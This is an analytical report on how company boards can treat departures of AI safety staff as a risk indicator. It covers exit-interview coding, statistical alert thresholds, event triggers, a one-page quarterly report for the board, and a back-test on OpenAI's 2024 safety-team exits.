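As with reason codes, two people should independently sort the answers into a fixed list of themes, so the company can count how many leavers raised each one. A theme doesn't have to be a reason for leaving. For example, someone who resigned to care for a parent may still mention that tests were always rushed.

Suppose seven of the invented company's nine safety leavers gave interviews, as did 12 of the 18 people who left the comparator team:

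| Theme | Safety staff (7 interviewed) | Comparator team (12 interviewed) |
|---|---|---|
| Promised computing power or staff never arrived | 5 | 4 |
| Pay or shares | 4 | 8 |
| Too little time to test before a release | 4 | 1 |
| Nobody answered a concern | 3 | 2 |
| Relations with a manager | 2 | 4 |
| The company skipped a required test | 1 | 0 |

A report could say that 71% of safety leavers complained about resources, compared with 33% of the comparator team. But the 71% is five of the seven safety leavers interviewed, so one different answer would change it by 14 percentage points. Two others didn't give interviews, and depending on what they would have said, the share among all nine is between 56% and 78%.

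The gap between the teams is also weaker evidence than it looks. Fisher's exact test gives it a one-sided p-value of about 13%. The p-value for testing time is about 4%, which is below the usual 5% threshold but above the threshold of about 0.8% that applies after correcting for six themes.

Percentages can also mislead when compared from year to year. If two of four leavers complained about resources last year and five of seven did this year, a chart would show a rise from 50% to 71%. If one fewer person had complained this year, the second figure would be 57%. The board should see the counts, which make it obvious how few people are involved.

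Even a few exit interviews can be useful when leavers independently make the same complaint. Harvard Business Review describes a financial company where a 17-person department shrank to eight within a year of a new manager's arrival, after four people resigned and five transferred. All four who resigned said in their exit interviews that the manager lacked leadership skills. An executive who read the interviews concluded that the company was promoting people for their technical skill, and the company changed its promotion process.

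### Counting unresolved concerns

The themes show what leavers complained about, but the board also needs a list of specific safety concerns that remain unresolved. A concern is specific if the leaver names a model, test, safeguard or decision that someone could check. "Executives don't care about safety" is too vague for the list and belongs under a theme. A concern stays unresolved until the company has fixed the problem or given a written reason for not doing so.

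At the invented company, the seven interviews might produce this list at the end of December:

| Concern | Leavers who mentioned it | First raised | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers refused computing power for tests of misalignment | 3 | March | Open |
| A misuse filter failed on requests in Portuguese | 1 | May | Fixed in June |
| The company tested an early version of a model for help with biological weapons, but not the version it released | 1 | Exit interview | Open |

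The company has two unresolved concerns. It counts concerns rather than people, so three leavers describing the same refusal count as one concern. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft lists the backlog and age of concerns among its possible indicators, and the report could add that the oldest has been open for nine months. It could also mention that the company first heard one of the two at an exit interview, which suggests that someone didn't feel able to use the normal channels or didn't think it worthwhile.

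The untested model matters more than anything else in either table, even though only one person mentioned it. If the leaver is right, the company released a model without a test it considers necessary. Counting leavers helps estimate how widespread an experience was, but whether the company ran a test doesn't depend on how many people noticed, and in a specialised team perhaps only one person was in a position to know. The company's logs should record which version it tested, so the committee could have an answer within a day. If a colleague repeated the test later, the logs will record that too, and the committee can close the concern without judging the leaver's motives.

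Even if the other six people said nothing about the test and the year's departure rate is normal, that is not a reason to wait. The draft nuclear guidance warns that no single indicator is enough to identify weaknesses in a working environment, and this applies to a low count of complaints too.

### Protecting people who could be identified

SHRM notes that confidentiality is harder to assure where few people leave. Even "an evaluator who left in May" may describe only one person. The company can leave out job titles and dates, paraphrase quotations, and combine several years of responses on any theme that fewer than three people raised. Combining responses this way would have hidden the concern about the untested model, so specific concerns need different treatment. The interviewer can agree the wording of a concern with the leaver before passing it on. The committee can then ask for the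 logs of every pre-release test that year, so that its request doesn't reveal which test the leaver questioned.

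## Setting thresholds and reporting to the board

A committee can act at once on a leaver's report of an untested model, but a departure rate is less specific, so directors have to decide beforehand how high it must go before they act. The Institute of Operational Risk warns that indicators bring little benefit without such guidelines, and recommends several thresholds, with more senior people alerted at each one. In its example, a company usually has 50 to 100 open customer complaints a month. Local managers have to act at 100, divisional managers are alerted at 120, and general management at 150.

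Two alert levels are enough for safety-staff departures. At amber, directors must find out why people are leaving, and at red they must commission an independent review.

### Choosing the amber and red levels

The institute advises companies to collect at least six months of data, and preferably a year's, and then to set the lowest threshold where the figures start to cause slight discomfort. That suits complaints, which are numerous. But a safety team may have only nine departures in a year, and how uncomfortable directors feel about that number could depend on that week's news. They can instead decide how often they are willing to investigate a normal year, and set the threshold to match that false alarm rate.

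Suppose the invented company starts the year with 60 people on its safety roster. Going by the comparator team's record in earlier years, and allowing for length of service, it expects 7.5 of them to leave in a normal year, or 12.5%. The binomial formula then gives the chance of reaching each possible threshold:

| Departures in the year | False alarms (true rate 12.5%) | Doublings detected (true rate 25%) |
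|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 21% | 95% |
| 11 or more | 12% | 91% |
| 12 or more | 7% | 85% |
| 13 or more | 3% | 77% |
| 14 or more | 1.5% | 67% |
| 15 or more | 0.6% | 55% |

An amber alert might take two directors a total of 20 hours, so the board could accept a false alarm in one normal year out of eight and set the amber threshold at 11 departures. A red alert would lead to an independent review, which is a much greater burden and unsettles the staff, so the board could set that threshold at 14, which only about one normal year in 70 would reach. A doubled departure rate is much easier to detect in the larger group. A threshold with a 7% false alarm rate detects 85% of doublings among 60 people, compared with 58% on a team of 20.

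The committee can check the count every quarter without causing more false alarms. The count starts at zero on January 1 and can only rise, so it reaches 11 during the year only if the year's total is at least 11. A rolling 12-month count would reach the threshold by chance more often, because each quarterly check would cover a different 12 months.

An annual count responds slowly to a sudden rush of departures. If six people resigned in January and February, the count would still be five short of amber. The board could therefore also treat six departures in one quarter as amber. That happens in about 1.4% of normal quarters, and the two rules together would give a false amber in fewer than one normal year in five.

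Some of the institute's other suggestions work badly for so few people. It expects companies to tighten their thresholds as they become more aware of risk, but lowering the amber threshold from 11 departures to nine would cause a false alarm in a third of normal years. The institute warns that people ignore alerts after too many false ones. It also suggests alerts for steady rises, such as 50, 60, 70 and then 80 complaints. With about two departures a quarter, a steady rise could be zero, one, two and then three, so the alert would go off in a year with only six departures, fewer than usual.

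### Events that need no statistics

Some events call for a director's attention however few people have left. A company can list them in advance, along with what each one obliges people to do:

| Event | Duty | Who carries it out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety lead leaves | Interview the lead | A director who isn't an executive | Before the last working day |
| | Write a plan for covering the work | The head of research | 30 days after notice |
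| The company dismisses a member of the safety staff | Check the grounds, the dates and how the company treated similar cases | A lawyer hired by the committee | Before the dismissal, or within 14 days if the person has to go at once |
| The company dissolves a safety team or merges it into another | Write a staffing plan that gives each of the team's tasks to a named person | The executive who ordered the change | Before the change, with a check by the committee 90 days later |
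| A leaver raises a specific concern that remains unresolved | Review the concern against the company's records | Internal audit, with a technical adviser | Five working days, or before the next release if that is sooner |
| Departures reach amber | Interview the leavers and their managers | Two directors who aren't executives | 30 days |
| Departures reach red | Decide whether the remaining staff can carry out the required tests | The committee | Before the next release |
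| | Review why people left | An outside reviewer | 60 days |

The definition of a safety lead also has to be in writing. It could cover anyone who runs a safety team or signs off on safety test results. If the invented company has five such people and they leave at the normal rate, a director would do one of these interviews about every 20 months.

OpenAI would have set off three of the four event triggers in 2026 alone, through its July merger of safety into research, the departure of its head of safety systems and the October dismissals.

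Executives may object most to the rule on dismissals, because safety staff handle secrets, a company sometimes has to remove someone within the hour, and a researcher who expected a director to intervene might become careless. But the lawyer can't veto a dismissal, so the company could still remove someone immediately. After OpenAI's October dismissals, a check of its files would, within two weeks, have either given the directors an independent basis for confirming the company's stated grounds or alerted them that the files didn't support those grounds.

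A red rating shouldn't stop a release automatically. Departures are weak evidence of danger, and an automatic halt would let a group of employees block any model by resigning together. The committee has to decide whether enough people remain to run the tests the company requires before a release, which is a narrower question and easier to check.

### Who compiles the report and who receives it

Safety staff may be leaving because of executives' decisions about budgets, promotions or releases, so executives shouldn't control the report. The personnel department can count joiners and leavers from payroll records, and internal audit can check the counts. The institute similarly recommends that auditors validate how a company chooses its indicators and how the data reach management. The outside interviewer sends unresolved concerns and the themes from exit interviews directly to the committee.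 Executives receive the report on the same day as the directors and can attach a written reply, but they can't edit the report.

At OpenAI, the natural recipient of a report on safety-staff departures is the Safety and Security Committee. The company restructured in October 2025 under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which places the committee within the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Below the committee, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024 (Fortune, 2025), so he would not receive a report critical of management as a member.

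The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, although he can attend all the company's board meetings. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, was joining the committee. He has the technical knowledge to interview a departing evaluator, but like Kolter, he has no vote on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, says the foundation's other nine directors serve on both boards.

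Kolter has a right to the information the company's board regularly receives, and to anything else it receives about safety and security. If nobody prepares departure figures for that board, the committee will have to ask for them. It may also need help using them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by advocacy groups written before Christiano's appointment, found no public evidence that the committee's part-time directors had any dedicated staff.

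The agreement offers a remedy. It requires the company to provide, free of charge, the people and resources that the foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. An analyst and an outside interviewer would be a modest request. The committee has already used stronger powers. Kolter testified in court in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others.

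OpenAI has also begun letting four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists discussions with employees among its protocols. Assessors who already know the systems could make good exit interviewers, but they depend on OpenAI for access. Departing employees might also hesitate to speak to them, since Korbak said OpenAI had dismissed him over his communications with METR.

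Anthropic's arrangements are different, and they changed again when it became a listed company on November 19, 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders control the election of the other three. Anthropic says its president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a director. A report addressed to the full board would therefore reach the two executives most responsible for whatever it described.

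The better recipients are the directors whom the Trust elects, meeting without the executives. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), lists three of them in October (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and one vacant seat. While that seat is empty, the Trust's directors make up only half of a six-member board, although the Trust is entitled to elect a majority. A board of six could tie, and under the rules before the listing the chief executive could break a tie.

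The trustees should get a copy too. According to Anthropic, they choose directors and advise the board and the company's leaders on reducing risk. They own no shares in the company, so they lose no money if its value falls. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported another appointment in October.

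The trustees can more easily notice that directors have ignored a report than judge what the report means for a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and that the founders and employees can together overrule it. A technical adviser would help with the lack of specialists but would not remove the limits on the Trust's power. It is also unclear how far directors could act on a red alert. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic to refer model release decisions to its board.

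### A one-page quarterly report

The invented company's safety committee might receive the report below in January. It covers the year in which nine of the 60 people on the roster left, but this time we assume the company did not replace them all immediately.

| Safety staff report | October to December | Full year |
|---|---|---|
| Roles on the roster | 60 | 60 |
| Departures (amber 11, red 14) | 3 | 9 |
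| Resignations, dismissals, paid exits | 2, 1, 0 | 7, 1, 1 |
| Regretted departures | 2 | 6 |
| Moved to other work and still employed | 0 | 6 |
| Departures per 100 person-years | Too few to compare | Safety staff 15, comparator team 9 |
| Rate ratio, with 95% interval | Too few to compare | 1.7 (0.7 to 3.9) |
| Ratio after allowing for length of service | Too few to compare | 1.2 |
| Vacant roles on December 31 | 5 | 5 |
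| Median time to refill a role | 5 months (2 roles) | 4 months (10 roles) |
| Leavers interviewed | 2 of 3 | 7 of 9 |
| Main themes at exit | Testing time (2) | Missing computing power or staff (5), pay (4), testing time (4) |
| Left over safety concerns about the company | 1 | 3 to 5, with 1 unknown |
| Event triggers | 1 dismissal, 1 unresolved concern | Also 1 dissolved team and 1 older unresolved concern |

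The narrative underneath should fit in a paragraph:

> Nine people left, two fewer than the amber level. Longer service explains most of the gap with the comparator team, and chance could explain the rest. Five of the nine had belonged to the alignment team, which the company dissolved in July. Three leavers said managers had refused computing power for tests of misalignment, a concern that has been open since March. One leaver said the company had tested only an early version of a released model for help with biological weapons. Internal audit has asked for the logs and will report by January 9. The committee needs to decide whether the next release should wait for that report.

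Someone outside the research and safety departments should write the narrative, and it should end with any decision the committee has to make. Here the departure count is below amber, but two specific concerns still require action.

The interval comes from the same kind of exact calculation used for a single team's rate. It means that safety staff's underlying departure rate could be anywhere from somewhat below the comparator team's to almost four times as high. A director who saw only "1.7" could easily treat it as stronger evidence than it is.

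The Institute of Operational Risk prefers percentages to raw numbers, on the grounds that managers can interpret a turnover percentage without knowing how many staff there are. With only nine leavers, the report should give both the percentage and the number.

Vacancies measure lost capacity more directly than departures do. Fifteen roles became vacant during the year, nine because people left the company and six because they moved to other work. The company has refilled ten, in a median of four months. That median leaves out the roles that are proving hardest to fill, so the report should also list how long each of the other five has been empty. An executive could remove a vacancy from the list by abolishing the role, so a role stays on the list until someone fills it or the committee agrees that the company no longer needs it.

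### When hardly anyone leaves

If only two people leave the following year, executives will probably present this as good news. They may be right, but it could also mean that people who wanted to leave had reasons to wait.

A low departure rate may partly reflect staff waiting for money they are due. Fore (2026) describes the fortunes that employees could make from Anthropic's listing, and reports that the company's leaders were worried about staff putting money before the mission. Companies often bar employees from selling shares for some months after a listing, which can postpone departures just as a retention bonus does. The committee can ask how many safety staff have a large payment due in the next two quarters, and treat a low departure rate before then as provisional.

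Fear can also keep people in their jobs. A researcher whose visa depends on the employer, or who has seen colleagues dismissed after a dispute, may keep quiet and stay. The company would then have few departures and few complaints.

Others stay because they think they can do more good inside. Christiano made that judgment about joining OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. A safety researcher who reasons this way may become more determined to stay as the danger grows.

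Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 raised public questions about what low attrition at Anthropic means. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly.

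Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who each lead safety work at Anthropic, agreed with parts of this and kept their jobs. Hubinger wrote that the company lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said researchers had only methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

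Published figures didn't show any of this. Anthropic had the best two-year retention in SignalFire's comparison, but according to Jackson, that figure covered people hired by early 2023, so it couldn't have reflected what anyone thought in the summer of 2026.

A current figure could even have moved in the wrong direction. Coxon worked on model training, so he would probably have been counted in the comparator team, and his resignation would have made the safety team look slightly better by comparison. At the invented company, one more departure from the comparator team lowers the rate ratio from 1.7 to 1.6.

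The episode also has a more favourable reading. Two senior people publicly contradicted the industry's reassurances and stayed in their jobs, which suggests that they, at least, were not afraid to speak. In Hirschman's terms, they chose voice over exit, which a board should prefer to a quiet resignation. But they are only two people, and team leads have more protection than junior evaluators. Staff can also speak freely without changing anything.

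The statements gave Anthropic's directors something to follow up. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* (2026) quotes the company's reply, which cited its safeguards, its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. It also reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low but worried about AI systems that help to build more capable successors. Both could be right, since a company can have safeguards for today's models without having a plan for superintelligence.

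His warning therefore gave directors good reason to ask about later models, though little reason to hold back a current one. They could ask who was responsible for writing the missing plan, when it was due, and what the company would do if its models could automate most AI research before the plan was ready.

Directors shouldn't have to wait for a resignation to hear about safety concerns. Nolan reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, and none had to resign to do so.

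A committee can require interviews with current staff when unusually few people leave. The Institute of Operational Risk describes thresholds with a lower limit as well as an upper one, and the lower limit for the roster of 60 could be three departures a year. The chance of three or fewer departures is about 5% in a normal year, but about 48% if money or fear has halved the departure rate. If three or fewer people left in a year, the outside interviewer would have to speak to ten current safety staff, chosen at random, within 60 days. The interviewer could ask what would make them leave and what concerns they had decided not to raise.

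The lower limit would still miss about half of such years, and frightened people may not confide in an interviewer the company pays. Interviewing people every year, whatever the departure rate, would be safer if the committee can afford it.

### If the indicator becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular value. This applies strongly to departures. If the head of research earns a bonus for keeping regretted departures below six, the easiest ways to do it are to relabel exits or move people off the roster. The company can audit for those, but it is much harder to detect a manager who offers unhappy researchers large bonuses or stops hiring people likely to object to a release. Both tactics lower the departure rate, and the second also keeps out the people most likely to warn the board.

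Directors should use the indicator to prompt questions and never to set anyone's pay, as is usually recommended. This rules out one of the institute's optional additions, a target value that managers try to reach. A sensible target for customer complaints might be 30 a month, but the board can't say whether four safety resignations would be better than eight without knowing the reasons.

Even if pay doesn't depend on the count, executives have a reason to keep it at 13, because they will want to avoid an independent review. The institute describes a similar problem with managers who repeatedly let a figure get close to its limit before acting, and suggests a separate alert for that habit. For departures, it would be simpler to make the questions depend less on the count. If directors interview two randomly chosen leavers every quarter, or the only leaver if there is just one, an executive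 gains less by staying just below a threshold. Event triggers also help, because keeping the total low doesn't prevent a review of a dismissal.

The rule about pay also has to cover the head of safety. A bonus for low attrition would reward that person for persuading an unhappy researcher to delay resigning until January, when the annual count resets.

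## Testing the indicators on the 2024 departures

At least 17 people who worked on AI safety left OpenAI in 2024, and the company dissolved two safety teams. Journalists named the people and dated many of the exits, so this is the best public record for testing the indicators. The test is easier than using them at the time would have been, because we now know that 2024 was an unusual year.

### The record

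The largest group to leave came from Superalignment, a team OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how humans could control AI much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. In November 2023, Sutskever and other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The departures began about three months later.

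| Person | 2024 exit | Work | How they left | Stated reason | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February | Superalignment | Resigned | Lost faith in OpenAI's decisions about AGI | None found |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Governance | Resigned | Lost trust in the leadership | None found |
| Cullen O'Keefe | By mid-May | Governance | Resigned | None found | None found |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | By mid-May | Superalignment | Dismissed | Alleged leaks, according to press reports | None found |
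| Ilya Sutskever | May | Co-led Superalignment | Resigned | A personal project | Own company |
| Jan Leike | May | Co-led Superalignment | Resigned | The company's priorities, too little computing power | Anthropic |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov | Between May and August | AGI safety | Left | None found | None found |
| Jeffrey Wu | July | AGI safety | Left | None found | None found |
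| John Schulman | August | Led alignment work | Resigned | More hands-on alignment research | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | October | Led AGI Readiness | Resigned | Limits on publishing, more independence | Independent policy work |
| Lilian Weng | November | Led safety systems | Resigned | Ready for something new | Thinking Machines Lab |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

The public often learned the reasons for departures late or not at all. Gizmodo's list of departures dates William Saunders's resignation to February and calls the reason unclear. According to TechTarget, Saunders explained in September to a Senate subcommittee that he no longer believed OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. Anyone coding his departure from public evidence in the spring would have had to record the reason as unknown.

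Leike and Sutskever announced their exits on May 14, Leike with the words "I resigned", according to Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*. Leike gave his reason three days later, on Friday, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune (2024)). He added, in a passage Salib quotes, that his team had been "struggling for compute". Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely and that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally.

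Two of those who left later took care not to blame the company. Schulman wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area" (The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quits OpenAI to join arch rival AI startup Anthropic*). Weng, who joined OpenAI in 2018, said she had "extremely high confidence" in the team she was leaving (AI News' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*).

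Brundage's departure is the hardest to code. He accepted that a company may limit what its researchers publish, but wrote that for him "the constraints have become too much". He also said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggests another motive. OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's job over the years, and its new chief economist was about to take over his economic research team. Under the rules for reason codes, research freedom gets most of the weight because Brundage stated it, and loss of influence gets a little because it is inferred.

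Of the 17 people who left, Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike said they had left over safety at the company. The evidence is weaker for Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman, for Brundage, and for Wu, who told Vox in September that OpenAI had reinterpreted its mission to fit profit. Schulman and Weng gave other reasons. A board relying on public evidence would report three to six safety-related departures, and would not know why nine of the 17 left.

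### What the company said

OpenAI described the end of Superalignment as a way to spread the team's work through the research organisation. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) quotes the company saying this had begun "weeks ago", which would mean it started before the two leaders announced their exits. Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then posted a longer statement that he and Altman had both signed, saying OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety.

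OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and society were for AGI, ended in October. Brundage wrote in his farewell note, reproduced in *End of an Era* in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, that his economists would report to the chief economist, other staff would join other teams, and some projects would go to a new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI offered to support his independent work with funding, computing credits and early access to models, and a spokesperson said the company was excited to follow that work.

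The note also contains evidence against the idea that OpenAI's staff were too frightened to speak. Brundage told colleagues that people almost always overestimate the consequences of raising a concern. But his job as a senior adviser was to tell executives what they were getting wrong, and he wrote that some people had thanked him for asking questions they evidently felt unable to ask themselves.

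### Who was in the 30

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI and about 16 of them remained. He had quit in April, so he was counting from outside, although he still had friends there. He didn't publish a list. In its statement to Goldman, OpenAI defended its safety record but gave no figures.

He meant a narrower group than "safety staff" has meant so far. AGI safety covers techniques for keeping a future, much more capable system under control. Goldman notes that other OpenAI employees worked on the safety of existing models, and Weng's safety systems team would mostly have been among them.

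A headcount reconciliation shows what else is missing:

30 + hires and transfers in − departures − transfers out = 16

If nobody joined the group or moved to other work, 14 people left the company. Three new hires among the 16 would raise that number to 17, while transfers to other work would lower it. Kokotajlo said that after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, some of its remaining members moved to teams where they could do similar work, but it is unclear whether he counted them among the 16.

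Goldman's article names ten people who left besides Kokotajlo. An earlier list of seven, in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, adds Saunders, O'Keefe, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. That makes 15 people known to have left by late August, close to the gap of about 14, so the count doesn't depend on treating transfers as departures.

The fit could still be partly luck. Sutskever was chief scientist of the whole company, and Schulman took over Leike's alignment work only in May, so Kokotajlo may not have had either in mind. Without them the list has 13 names, or 11 if the two dismissals are also excluded.

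The figure also changed as others repeated it. Fourteen of 30 is 47%, which Goldman called "nearly half". By October, Obsolete was citing the same article for the claim that more than half had left.

### How likely 14 departures were

OpenAI's two-year retention of 67% gives a rough idea of normal turnover. Eight months is a third of two years, so the share of people who stay for eight months is the cube root of 0.67, or about 87.5%. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months.

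If each of the 30 people had a 12.5% chance of leaving and decided independently, the binomial probability that 14 or more would leave would be about one in 220,000. Journalists would have noticed a loss like this in any safety team, which makes a striking case easier to find. But even among 100 such teams, the chance that at least one would lose that many people would be only about one in 2,200.

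Changing the assumptions makes a large difference:

| Assumption | Departures | Chance of that many or more |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's count, normal turnover | 14 of 30 | 1 in 220,000 |
| Only the 11 names left after the strictest exclusions | 11 of 30 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Turnover in this group is normally twice as high | 14 of 30 | 1 in 120 |
| People leave in pairs | 7 of 15 pairs | 1 in 800 |
| People leave in groups of five | 3 of 6 groups | 1 in 34 |
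| The group has 100 people and nobody else left | 14 of 100 | 1 in 3 |

Ordinary turnover does not explain the first five rows well. Even under the extreme assumption that the researchers stayed or left in groups of five, losing three of the six groups would be unusual. If they did leave in groups, directors would want to know what each group was reacting to.

The last row is the most serious challenge to the indicators. A company that defined safety staff broadly might have had 100 of them, and 14 departures in eight months would then be close to the 12.5 expected. The row assumes that none of the other 70 left, which is unlikely. Even so, a board could have seen a reassuring company-wide figure for safety staff while the people working on the longest-term risks were leaving at several times the normal rate. A company with a specialised group like this should name it in advance and count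 its departures separately.

The retention figure is also an imperfect baseline because it covers staff from every part of OpenAI, but only those hired by early 2023. A better baseline would be the departure rate of researchers on the capability teams over the same eight months, which OpenAI could easily have calculated.

Unlike the arithmetic above, one odd piece of evidence from before the departures bears on motive. During the crisis of November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* examined a copy with 702 signatures. Leike, Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe were not on it. About 9% of the staff were missing from that copy. At that rate, fewer than one of The Decoder's seven leavers would be missing, but at least five were.

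Some of the five may have signed later, and Gizmodo looked them up only after they had left. Nobody has checked how many of the other employees whose names were missing stayed. But the pattern suggests that disagreement with the leadership came before the departures, which fits Kokotajlo's statement that he had been thinking of leaving before the crisis. A board shouldn't use such a letter as a watch list, because employees would learn to sign everything.

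### Executives left too, while the company doubled

A sceptical director could have argued that the safety departures may have been part of turmoil across the whole company, because other staff were leaving too. Peter Deng, the vice-president for consumer products, left in August, and Brockman began a sabbatical the same month. After Schulman's exit, only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained, according to Fortune (2024). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in September.

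That is hard to believe as a full explanation, given the size of the loss. If the other 740 or so employees had left at the rate Kokotajlo described, about 345 of them would have gone by late August. The departure of a handful of executives isn't evidence of losses on that scale. The founders' exits are also spread over almost nine years, so they are weak evidence about 2024.

The executive exits may also have been related to safety. Meyer writes that Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. She could have left for the same reason as some of the safety researchers, and if so, comparing safety staff with executives would hide the problem.

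OpenAI meanwhile grew from about 770 people in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. Its average headcount was around 1,235, so losing 14 people added only about one percentage point to its attrition rate. The AGI safety group was about 3.9% of the company at the start. If OpenAI hired nobody new for that work, the 16 who remained were about 0.9% by October. The group would have needed about 66 people to keep its original share.

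Longer records weakly support the same conclusion. Obsolete looked up four papers from 2019 and 2020 that Brundage had written with colleagues and found that five of their 29 OpenAI authors were still at the company. At the turnover rate SignalFire measured, about 11 would have remained. However, some authors may be counted twice, and several left together to found Anthropic.

### When each threshold would have fired

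The invented company with 60 safety staff set its thresholds so that chance alone would trigger amber in at most one normal year in eight and red in at most about one in 70. A roster of 30 people who leave at OpenAI's normal rate would have about 5.4 departures in an average year. The same limits put amber at nine departures (8% of normal years) and red at 11 (1.3%). Five departures in one quarter, which happens in 1.4% of normal quarters, would also be amber.

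Suppose all 15 people who had left by late August were on that roster on January 1. The year would have gone like this:

| 2024 | What happened | What would have fired |
|---|---|---|
| February | Saunders resigned | An unresolved concern, if he had raised one at exit |
| April | Kokotajlo resigned | Nothing |
| By mid-May | OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov | Dismissal, twice |
| May | Sutskever and Leike left, Superalignment ended | Safety lead, twice; dissolved team; unresolved concern |
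| May to August | Eight more people left | Amber by early August, red by August 26 |
| July | OpenAI moved the head of Preparedness to other work | Nothing |
| August | Schulman left | Safety lead |
| October | Brundage left, AGI Readiness ended | Safety lead; dissolved team |
| November | Weng left | Safety lead |

The annual thresholds can't be dated more closely because six of the eight summer leavers have no public exit date. The count was seven in mid-May, two short of amber. Wu's exit in July and Schulman's in early August would have brought it to nine even if all the others left later. The quarterly rule may have been triggered on May 14, when the departures of Sutskever and Leike brought the second quarter's count to at least three, but only if two of the three undated exits (O'Keefe and the two dismissals) had happened since April 1.

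Events would therefore have alerted the board well before the annual count did, which weakens the case for using the departure rate as an early warning. By May 15, when the annual count was still below amber, Hetzner was already reporting fears that OpenAI's safety team was being hollowed out. Later in the summer, the board could have used the count to confirm that the losses had continued after the headlines stopped.

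The back-test also shows a gap in the list of events. In July, OpenAI took Aleksander Mądry off Preparedness, the team that tested models for catastrophic risks before release. The Information reported that the company told staff he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but that someone who had seen the announcement thought the new job was much less prominent. Mądry didn't leave the company, so his move would not have added to the departure count or triggered the rule about safety leads. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". The rule should cover any safety lead who leaves the role, including one who moves to another job in the company.

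His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, took over Preparedness in July 2024 and had moved to a team working on healthcare by the following April. The public learned of the move from his LinkedIn page. He said he wanted to go back to building things. Two heads of the team had changed jobs within a year, and its attrition rate would have shown neither move.

The count excludes Suchir Balaji because he was not on any published list of safety staff. Balaji, a researcher who had spent nearly four years at OpenAI, left in August because he thought the company was breaking copyright law and that chatbots did society more harm than good.

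### What directors could have learned

Most of what the board needed to know in 2024 was in the company's own files, including whether the Superalignment team was getting the computing power it had been promised under the 20% pledge. Leike's complaint about computing power became public on May 17, and Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised share. A director could have found this out much earlier by asking for the team's requests, their dates and the answers. Executives might have had a defence, because the pledge was loosely worded and gave the company four years to meet it. The board could at least have heard both sides before the team's leaders resigned.

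Saunders told the Senate in September that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security would have let employees bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. That claim is specific enough for a security auditor to test. If an interviewer had asked him in February what the company should check before its next release, the directors might have learned of the problem seven months earlier. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI asked, or whether he told anyone at the time. The exit agreement then in force gave him good reason to say little.

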